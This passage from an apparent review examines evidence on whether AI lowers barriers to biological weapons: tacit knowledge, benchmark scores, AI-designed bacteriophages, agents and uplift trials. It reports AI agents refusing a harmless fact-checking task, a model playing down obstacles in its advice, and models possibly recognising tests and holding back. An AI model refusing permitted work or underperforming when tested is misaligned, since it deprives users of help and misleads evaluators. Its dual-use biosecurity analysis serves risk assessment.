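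Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describe a London workshop where they brought the two sides together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel presented their findings on weapons programmes. One synthetic biologist replied that it was good to learn that his own laboratory was "a microcosm of 60 years of Soviet failure". He said that every laboratory has bad protocols and poor communication, and that engineering would remove many of these problems. This alarmed the security experts. Other synthetic biologists then explained that de-skilling only meant making the work more systematic, as in aircraft manufacture, where the parts are standard but hardly anyone could build an aircraft alone.

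"De-skilling" can therefore mean that anyone can do the work, or that a well-equipped organisation can do it with fewer master craftsmen. Claims about AI have the same ambiguity. In 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such a laboratory can reduce the skill its users need. But people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells or animals, and did not show that novices could do dangerous work. AutoDNA is clear evidence of de-skilling in the aircraft manufacturer's sense.

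The older debate also went on for years without a decisive test. In 2014 Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, asked on Twitter what fraction of the student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in engineering organisms, could reconstruct a viral pathogen if the rules allowed it. Marris answered that none could and Endy called that wishful thinking, but nobody was going to run the experiment.

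Even researchers who argued that tacit knowledge was a barrier to biological weapons did not think the barrier was fixed. Revill and Jefferson, writing before chatbots, concluded that information technology had already eroded parts of it, but that ignoring tacit knowledge still distorted people's view of the threat.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley: AI adds what was never scarce

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI adds only to explicit knowledge. She describes several "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge. Individuals hold personal knowledge, some of it so unconscious that they could not explain it to a colleague, let alone a machine. Teams hold communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when the members separate. Organisations hold more in their habits and the way they arrange work. No single person can have all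 of these, and in her view a weapons programme needs them all.

She accepts that AI may help experts, and wants researchers to observe scientists who use it and record what it does for them, instead of starting from worst-case scenarios.

Part of her argument is nearly true by definition. If whatever a model supplies counts as explicit knowledge because it is in words, then AI cannot supply tacit knowledge. But a threat assessment has to estimate how much practice a learner needs after good coaching, which this definition does not establish.

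Her cases also differ greatly from a small attack. In the interview she says that Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, had some of the country's best virologists, and they still needed five years to learn weapons work with training from experienced weapons scientists. American weapons scientists told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. Those times are for work to a military standard, and Stepnogorsk also had to produce on an industrial scale. The histories of large programmes contain little evidence of how hard the work would be for an attacker with lower standards.

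She would answer that small groups usually start with far less expertise than Vector did, so they have more to learn. That reply is strong for novices but much weaker for a trained scientist working alone. Marris and colleagues recall that investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to one professional biologist employed by the US Department of Defense. The case shows that an attack can happen without a weapons programme, but not that an individual can manage without an institution, because he had a government laboratory to work in.

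### Brent and McKelvey: the barrier was overstated

In a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey think that analysts should stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. Turner describes their reasoning in an earlier essay, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that each can be put into words and so stops being tacit. This leaves a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, on which a model can give guidance.

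Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. He learned from the internet and worked alone from idea to use. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between methods and recover from repeated setbacks. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemical work was clearly more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They offer their dialogues with the 2024 models as evidence that AI can already supply the guidance such work needs.

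The example refutes the strong claim that an untrained person can never complete a dangerous project with many steps using text and persistence. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often such people fail.

The case also comes from chemistry. In remarks that CNAS published, Danzig thought hands-on feel mattered less in chemistry than in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in her interview, attributes the difference to living organisms responding to conditions that nobody in the laboratory is measuring. A procedure with fewer steps can therefore be harder to repeat than a longer one, and an assessment based only on the complexity of the steps would miss this.

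The contrast is one of degree, though. Marris and colleagues object that Polanyi thought all scientific work involves tacit knowledge, and that Collins found it even in using bread machines. Danzig was also talking about trained chemists, whereas the Norwegian had no training. His success suggests that untrained people can acquire some practical skill on their own, which lends Brent and McKelvey some support. How far this applies to biology is unknown.

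The argument's larger gap is between describing a task and doing it. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers without any laboratory work. If a model can put every element of success into words, the knowledge was weak tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, but a reader may still be unable to carry out the task.

The bomb case is also hard to use as support for a claim about AI, because the man used the internet of about 2011 and no chatbot. If his case shows that the barrier was low, it was already low without AI. Brent and McKelvey could reply that AI would let less persistent people do what he did. That is plausible, but his case can't be evidence for it.

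The June 2025 version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* separately argues that existing benchmarks overlook the help AI gives to people who are already skilled, and these objections do not refute that criticism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also expects skilled people to gain more, so the two sides agree on this more than the titles of their papers suggest.

### SecureBio: which skills does an attacker need?

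In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to run a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a protocol to different equipment or conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years.

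Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that people lump it together with foundational skills, which makes the whole task seem harder than it is. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so an attacker might never need the judgement that takes years to acquire.

This scale is more consistent with the histories than the article's title implies. Adapting a production process, which Stepnogorsk's staff worked on, belongs at the slow end. SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept the same learning times and still disagree about whether a given attacker needs the skills that are slow to learn.

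The times rest largely on the authors' own experience, about 60 years of laboratory work in total. The authors also cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the roughly 7,500 students who enter iGEM each year. But a degree takes years of teaching, and Jefferson and colleagues used iGEM to argue the opposite case, since teams get a lot of guidance from senior staff and students with biological training do most of the laboratory work. Sociologists who followed one team reported that a student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because the project was too short for him to learn the basics and use them. The competition is good evidence that young people can learn these skills with mentors, but not that someone could learn them alone.

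Experienced people also disagree about how hard the basics are. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can measure out and transfer a liquid properly. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of such work. In an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a former Soviet weapons scientist first said that a terrorist group could easily make a weapon, but changed his mind after she asked him to go through the stages one at a time. Former American weapons scientists reacted in the same way. Her questions may have led them to this answer, but how easy an expert thinks a task is seems to depend a good deal on how much of it the expert has in mind.

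Active Site's trial is a more direct check because its novices worked independently for eight weeks. Only 12 of the 77 people in its AI group completed one of the standard laboratory tasks. Their progress was slower than a quick reading of SecureBio's scale would suggest, but the task also required planning at a computer, and many of them made mistakes in that part.

SecureBio's case depends most on its claim about the simplest route, which is also the hardest claim for outsiders to check because spelling out the route would be irresponsible. Readers therefore have to take it partly on trust. The claim also covers only the production of a pathogen, so even if it is right, it doesn't establish how much skill is needed for acquisition and delivery.

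### Testing the five premises

**Written instructions were not enough.** This premise combines two problems. Documents leave things out, and readers may be unable to carry out even complete instructions. AI has plainly eased the first problem. The Belfer Center's analysts go further and say that models can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Some evidence from tutoring points the same way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports the result in its title for expert tutors, and its researchers then gave such written-out expertise to novice tutors to use when answering students' mistakes. Tutoring is a favourable case, however, because a tutor's whole output is words.

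Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial were held back by wrong advice as well as by a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in the trial often gave bad advice on a task done at a computer, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. So part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was the result of faulty instructions, which developers are fixing. Fewer errors also help novices who cannot spot them. This premise has weakened more than any of the others.

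**People had to learn the skills side by side.** Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that learning skills nobody can put into words takes several months to a year of working together. AI would undermine this premise if it could watch a learner and correct mistakes as they happened. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, a headset system that does this in cleanrooms where engineers make microscopic devices. It tracks the wearer's gaze and surroundings and gives alerts and guidance in real time. In a single session, a novice wearing it performed an etching process about as well as an expert. This shows that a machine can do some of a teacher's work, but etching involves no living material and is only one of the many processes a trade requires.

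Ordinary chatbots are further from this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Active Site's account of its trial, reports that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. If online video demonstrations can replace some side-by-side teaching, the premise had weakened before AI arrived. The videos would then lower the barrier without adding to AI's uplift, because people without AI benefit from them too.

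**Each new site had to adapt the methods it received.** Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one delicate preparation technique. He mastered it there but could not make it work after returning home. AI can suggest what differs between two sites, but someone has to test each suggestion. Suppose that adapting a method takes 20 rounds of experiment at two weeks each. Good advice might cut the number of rounds to ten, saving 20 weeks, but it would not shorten each round. Experts would gain most because they can tell sensible suggestions from silly ones.

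Active Site supplied materials on request, so its trial barely tested this premise. Automation could do more to change it. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise transferable. For now, an expert must calibrate the machine for each new workflow, so the work of adapting moves from the user to whoever sets up the machine.

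**An organisation had to fit the stages together.** Marris and colleagues stress that each stage of the Soviet, American and Iraqi programmes needed a different team, and that these teams had to cooperate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that export controls make fitting the stages together harder for covert programmes, because these programmes have to combine equipment from suppliers whose products may not be compatible. AutoDNA showed that AI agents can coordinate instruments within one laboratory, but coordinating people and suppliers across a whole programme is a different task. The premise may matter little for a small attack, which can have fewer stages. The Norwegian bomber fitted his stages together alone and without AI, so his case narrows the premise's scope but doesn't show that AI has weakened it.

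**Secrecy hindered learning.** Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains in her interview that a scientist in a covert programme may not know who else is involved, and so can't ask the colleague who could solve a problem. Leaders also appoint people for loyalty. A dentist, for example, ran one facility in South Africa's programme. Fear of discovery also interrupts the work. Aum Shinrikyo shelved its weapons efforts several times because of police activity.

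AI affects only some of this. A scientist who can't ask a colleague could ask a chatbot, which needs no security clearance. If the company that runs the chatbot keeps records, the question may create a risk of discovery. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, could run on the programme's own computers. But no model can hide a building, make a loyal dentist competent at weapons work or keep work going during a police search. Participants in trials work openly, so trials provide almost no evidence on this premise.

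The table gives the position in late 2026. The last column is a judgement, and one good study could change most of its entries.

| Premise | What AI now offers | What remains untested or unchanged | Weight the old cases keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions were not enough | Answers to follow-up questions, unwritten tips, fewer errors than in 2025 | Whether novices can carry out good instructions, and notice the bad ones | Reduced, most of all for standard tasks |
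| People had to learn the skills side by side | Live coaching for one process outside biology; feedback on images | Coaching in work with living material | Somewhat reduced, partly because of video |
| Each new site had to adapt the methods it received | Suggestions about why a method fails | How many rounds of experiment this saves | Mostly intact for novices, less so for experts |
| An organisation had to fit the stages together | Planning, and control of instruments in a purpose-built laboratory | Coordination of people, suppliers and stages | Intact for large programmes, low for small attacks |
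| Secrecy hindered learning | Technical help without asking a colleague | Work in hiding, interruptions, choice of staff | Mostly intact, on thin evidence |

The rows can't be combined into a single discount for all actors, because actors depend on different premises. A novice depends most on instructions and teaching, where AI is improving fastest, but still has to cope when a method fails for some local reason. A state depends most on organisation and secrecy, and the Soviet and Iraqi histories are still nearly as good evidence about those as they were before AI. A trained biologist with a modest aim already has much of the skill and may need no organisation, so histories of military factories were weak evidence about such a person even before AI.

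## Reading benchmark scores and demonstrations of AI systems

Judging which barriers AI has weakened requires knowing what current models can do, and much of the published evidence on that comes from benchmarks. A benchmark costs much less than a trial involving people, so developers can run it again on every new model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study of eight AI companies by the research group Epoch AI, found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological test in the companies' latest model reports.

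A high score on a biosecurity benchmark can easily be mistaken for a measurement of danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to review what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Following one benchmark through the steps between its questions and a weapon shows why a score differs from such an estimate.

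### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another research organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, explains that each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find with a web search, and experts other than their writers reviewed them. A similar question about baking might show a loaf with a wet layer at the bottom, list what the baker did, and offer five statements about the cause. Experienced bakers would know the answer, though few recipes mention it.

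To get a question right, the test-taker has to pick out every true statement and no false ones, so scores understate how much the test-taker knows. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, gets 24% of the questions right. At 90% per statement the score is 59%, and with guessing it is 3%.

Virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in April 2025, beating 94% of the virologists. The 94% is a ranking, though people sometimes mistake it for a score, and o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

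That result is now out of date. TakeoverBench lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest of these scores is more than two and a half times the expert average.

Small differences between scores mean little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model called Beam, reports that the full test has 279 questions. A score near 50% on that many questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the two Opus scores are effectively the same. Beam's score covers only the 107 questions that need no image, which raises the margin to more than nine points. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions, close to their score on the full test, but a model that reads text better than images could score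 much higher on this subset than on the full test.

### From a score to a weapon

**A correct answer doesn't demonstrate all of the laboratory skill that the question is meant to test.** The question writer has already noticed a problem, decided which details matter and supplied a usable image. A person in a laboratory has to do all of this first, and may not notice for weeks that anything is wrong. The question also comes with a short list of statements that includes the answer, which a stuck researcher doesn't have. VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse. Harmless and harmful work share many laboratory methods, so it is reasonable to extend the results to harmful work, but doing so still relies on an assumption.

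**A model with the knowledge may still give poor advice.** A good adviser asks about the user's situation, puts the important points first and admits to guessing. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts who probed the model found that it offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until they challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The card also calls the model highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis. A benchmark of short, well-framed questions mostly tests what these models do well.

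**A user with good advice may still fail at the work.** The user has to ask the right question, understand the answer, notice if it is wrong and do the work by hand. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Only a few people took part, but the result matches Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's prediction about users without training. Only trials with people can test whether users can do all this, or measure uplift. In Active Site's laboratory trial, most of the novices with AI failed to complete one of the standard tasks, although a model had already outscored most virologists on VCT.

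**A weapon requires more than success in the laboratory.** VCT covers laboratory virology, which is mainly relevant to production, so even a perfect score would provide almost no information about the other stages. Because the test is so narrow, it can also miss help that a model does give. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 rated it as very strong at logistics and at choosing between scenarios, which virology questions would not have revealed.

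### Why low scores were more useful than high ones

A benchmark is like the theory part of a driving test, which can show that someone isn't ready to drive alone but not that they can drive. If an attacker would need help with troubleshooting and a model can't troubleshoot, the model can't supply that help, whatever happens at the later steps. If the model scores highly, it may be able to help with troubleshooting, but every later step is still untested.

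A low score can rule out a risk only if the attacker needs the tested skill from the model and the testers have seen the model's best performance. Developers could rely on this reasoning while their models scored badly, but by 2025 several no longer could, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes this decision for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that can use a computer, describes a similar decision and states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

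Anthropic now applies the rule-out argument to a more demanding threshold, which is whether a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not fill that role because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made some mistakes that only people with a lot of expertise could catch. Anthropic (2026) had already said that its judgement on biology was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models.

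These conclusions depend heavily on people's ratings. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. But it estimates that fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of those three thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the other gave it a score of zero. With so few raters, replacing one could change the result. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had brought in outsiders for other risks. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, it is hard to tell whether the evidence really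 rules out a dangerous model or whether evaluators habitually find the newest model only slightly better than the last.

### What pushes scores up or down

**Saturation** occurs when models do so well that a benchmark can no longer separate them. Epoch AI found that public biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including ones designed to measure practical laboratory skill. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, every recent model answers the same 70 correctly, and ten have mistakes in the answer key, so no model gets them right. Only 20 questions are still informative. A small rise in the overall score, from 80% to 85%, then means that a model has gone from answering half of those 20 correctly to answering three quarters.

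In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to look for the informative questions. This method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks had stopped being informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are the ones relevant to real-world risk. An overall average can therefore hide progress on those difficult tasks.

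**Contamination** occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. It raises scores because the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Keeping questions private only partly prevents this, because papers and websites may discuss the same cases. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If a model gets 65% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, contamination probably explains much of the difference.

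**Weak prompting**, or under-elicitation, lowers scores. Models often do better with clearer instructions, more time to reason or better tools. For example, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people on a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, and the model could use only a limited amount of computing and text. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates from wages and prices that the people received two to ten times the resources the model did. Money is a crude way to compare a person's effort with a machine's, but the review sensibly suggests that Anthropic could raise the model's limits and show whether its score keeps rising.

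**Refusals** caused by safeguards can make a model seem to know less than it does if a grader counts them as wrong answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. To address this problem, Anthropic runs some of its tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models without the usual safety training, though even these occasionally refuse. Models can also refuse harmless work. Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, but nearly every model he tried ended up refusing, so he did the checking himself.

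Tests with and without safeguards measure different things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A score for Mythos is a better guide to what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and a score for Fable is a better guide to what an ordinary user gets.

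**The conditions for the human experts** matter as much as those for the model. A model looks better against experts who answer from memory than against experts who can use a search engine. VCT's virologists had the internet, which made the comparison fairer. But at work they would also have colleagues to ask, the actual sample to examine and the chance to try again the next day, so a model that outscores them on the test wouldn't necessarily outperform them at work.

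**Models that recognise tests** may behave differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report raises this when discussing AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but it applies to biology tests too. A model that recognises a test could hold back or refuse more often, which would lower its score. Recognising a test can't help a model answer questions beyond its knowledge, unless it has seen those particular questions in its training data. Test awareness is therefore more of a reason to doubt a low score than a high one.

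Readers can correct for these effects only if developers describe their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what they should disclose, and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited. Readers need to know the model's version and safeguards, what tools it had, how many attempts it was given, and how the experts worked. They also need to know about changes to the test. For example, Anthropic recently updated its version of VCT to suit newer models, and judges that the scores remain comparable with older ones.

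### What the AI-designed bacteriophages showed

A demonstration shows that a particular team got an AI system to do something at least once. That is enough to refute a claim that it can't be done, but it doesn't show how often the method works, who else could use it or what would have happened without AI.

The best-known demonstration in this field involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues posted the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reported "the first generative design of viable bacteriophage genomes". A genome language model learns patterns in DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The news coverage came when *Science* published the work in August 2026, almost a year after the capability was first reported. Scientific American pointed out that the paper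 was already old by then and that the model is open-source.

The researchers used a natural bacteriophage called ΦX174 as their template. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the models generated about 700,000 designs. The researchers made the DNA for the 285 that looked most promising, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these attacked the bacteria more effectively than the natural virus. Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?* adds that none of the 16 grew in another laboratory strain of the same bacterial species, and that designs closer to the natural virus were more likely to work.

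About one in 18 of the chosen designs worked. The rate for the other 699,715 is unknown because nobody made them. To show how much the AI contributed, the experiment would also need a comparison, such as the number of working viruses the same team could have produced by altering ΦX174 as heavily with older methods.

The headline of McPhillips (2026), *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, exaggerates the result. "From scratch" leaves out the natural template, and "creates" credits the AI with work that people did, including choosing the designs, making the DNA and testing it. The New York Times (2026) was more careful, explaining that scientists had long been able to build viruses from manufactured genomes. The advance was that an AI model had written whole genomes that worked.

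"New" is the most disputed word. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (December 2026) answered "not really" and offered an analogy. Suppose someone further trains a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then gives it that poem's opening line and asks for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. A slightly altered *Ancient Mariner* would show that the model can reproduce that poem, not that it can write poetry.

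The analogy is a good answer to "from scratch", and it fits the higher success rate of designs close to the natural virus. It is less convincing as a full account of what the model did. A poem with a few words swapped is still a poem, but a few bad changes can stop a virus from working, so the model had to make changes that the virus could tolerate. Plenty of Room notes that many of the designs differ enough from known viruses to count as new species by some standards. A fair description is that the AI wrote working variations on a virus whose close relatives it was trained on, and that some of those variations were quite distant. The degree of similarity can change a reader's whole conclusion. *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks* raised an alarm about the preprint and later withdrew it, having misread how closely the genomes resembled known ones.

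In the demonstration, specialists with a good laboratory worked on a small, very well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. The result doesn't show that the same approach would work for viruses that infect people, and it provides almost no evidence about what novices could do. It does weaken one argument for dismissing the risk from expert teams, which is that AI models cannot design a whole working genome. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that researchers should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life.

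### Agents that operate biological software

Benchmarks such as VCT test how well a model answers questions, but an AI agent can also run programs and carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to improving on the results.

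Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish two ways AI could increase biological risk. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, while specialised biological models might "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents blur this distinction. An agent that can operate a specialised model makes it available to people who could not use it themselves, and lets experts try far more designs. Agents could also help people modify such models or build new ones. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, had a coding agent modify an existing biological model over a weekend, a job that had taken Black, an expert, several weeks.

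The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Lukosiute could use published code that did not exist when Black did the work, and the study had no control group. The modified model improved on the data used to train it, but the improvement on new data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't think the modified model raises the present risk, because other public models already do better. Their experiment had a sample of one and is a demonstration in the same sense as the bacteriophages.

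Agents change what a score implies about risk most where the work happens on a computer, because the agent does the task itself and the user no longer has to understand advice and carry it out. Many novices in Active Site's trial went wrong in the part they did at a computer, so an agent could remove that obstacle. A low score for a model without tools is also less reassuring than it was, since the same model might succeed with the right software. Testers therefore need to score the agent and its tools together. According to Righetti and colleagues, chatbot developers mostly test whether a model provides information or operates biological tools, and do not appear to study systematically whether it can modify or build them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests for biological AI models before release, but developers have run them for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

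These tools still depend on training data, and an agent can't make up for missing data by coding better or faster. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the public data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to gather.

Designs also need testing in a laboratory. Of the 285 bacteriophage designs that specialists judged most promising, 269 failed. An agent can produce more candidates, but someone has to make and test each one. That favours actors who already have laboratories and trained staff over a novice who has only the agent.

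## Reading trials in which people plan or answer questions with AI

Unlike benchmarks, paper trials include a person who has to ask the questions and decide what to believe. They involve no laboratory work, so even a large effect is only an effect on written plans and answers. But nearly all the published evidence on whether AI helps experts comes from these trials, because they take days instead of months.

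### How the design changes the result

The choice of participants determines the starting score, and so how many times over it can multiply. A novice who starts with 5% of the marks can triple that score, but an expert who starts with 50% can't. Skill with AI affects scores as well as skill in biology. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5, each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a practised user of language models, and will probably have got more out of the model than a biologist working alone would.

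The comparison group should have the internet but no AI. Search engines that return AI-written answers make this hard to arrange, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting checklist, warns that participants may also use chatbots after hours. Suppose AI raises the average score from 20 to 40, but half of the internet-only group secretly uses it and benefits fully. That group then averages 30, and the researchers measure a gain of 10 points instead of 20. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) had their internet-only participants search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023. That baseline is sensible for measuring AI's total effect, but it overstates what one new model adds to the models people already have.

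Short deadlines usually favour the AI group, because a chatbot can answer in seconds what might take an afternoon to find. Anthropic gave participants two days in its trial of Claude Opus 4 and four days in its trial of Claude Opus 4.5. The ratios it published imply that the internet-only group's average score rose from about 27% to about 34%, which Anthropic attributes to the extra time. A real attacker may have months, so a trial of a few days could overstate AI's advantage in finding information that a longer search would also turn up. It could also understate the advantage if people need weeks to learn to use a model well.

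Refusals lower the measured uplift, just as they lower benchmark scores, so a trial with safeguards on can't show how much the model would help if the safeguards failed.

Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, so longer answers can score higher. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants' responses averaged 92 words with AI and 41 without it. When Mythos 5 did slightly worse than an earlier model on an automated planning task, Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric. A rubric may also give the same credit for a minor detail as for one that the whole plan depends on, so some graders count fatal errors separately.

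### The null results of 2024

Two trials published in 2024 found no significant difference between people with and without AI. At RAND, Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, and gave some of them a language model as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares trials of this kind and gives the RAND trial's p-value as 0.64. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in 64% of such trials. This does not mean there is a 64% chance that AI made no difference.

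Each team produced one plan, so the researchers had only 15 results to compare, however many people took part. Even if they had divided the teams as evenly as possible, the trial would have had 80% power to detect only a very large effect, about 1.5 standard deviations. At that size, the average team with AI would outscore about 93% of the teams without it.

The RAND teams also used public models with safeguards on, and refusals hindered them. The result is therefore fair evidence that the chatbots of the time, as sold, did not transform a team's planning. It provides little evidence of how much the same models could have helped someone who had got past the safeguards.

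OpenAI's trial, the one whose scores Walsh multiplied together, avoided most of that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Its 100 participants were 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group had the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was significant. With about 25 people on each side, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average person with AI outscores nearly 80% of those without it. OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison when researchers make many, because one in 20 will look significant by luck. This makes a real effect easier to miss. With ten comparisons, the average person with AI has to outscore about 85% of those without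 it for the same 80% chance of detection.

OpenAI's result is consistent with either no uplift or a moderate gain for experts. Both trials are evidence against very large effects from models that are about three years old. Anyone who cites them as evidence about current models also has to argue that newer models add nothing, which later trials make hard to believe.

### Novices with the models of 2025

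Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for some questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

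After statistical adjustment, novices without AI answered correctly about 5% of the time and those with AI over 17%, roughly three and a half times as often. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. The effect is still large, and the whole interval is well above one, which would mean no difference.

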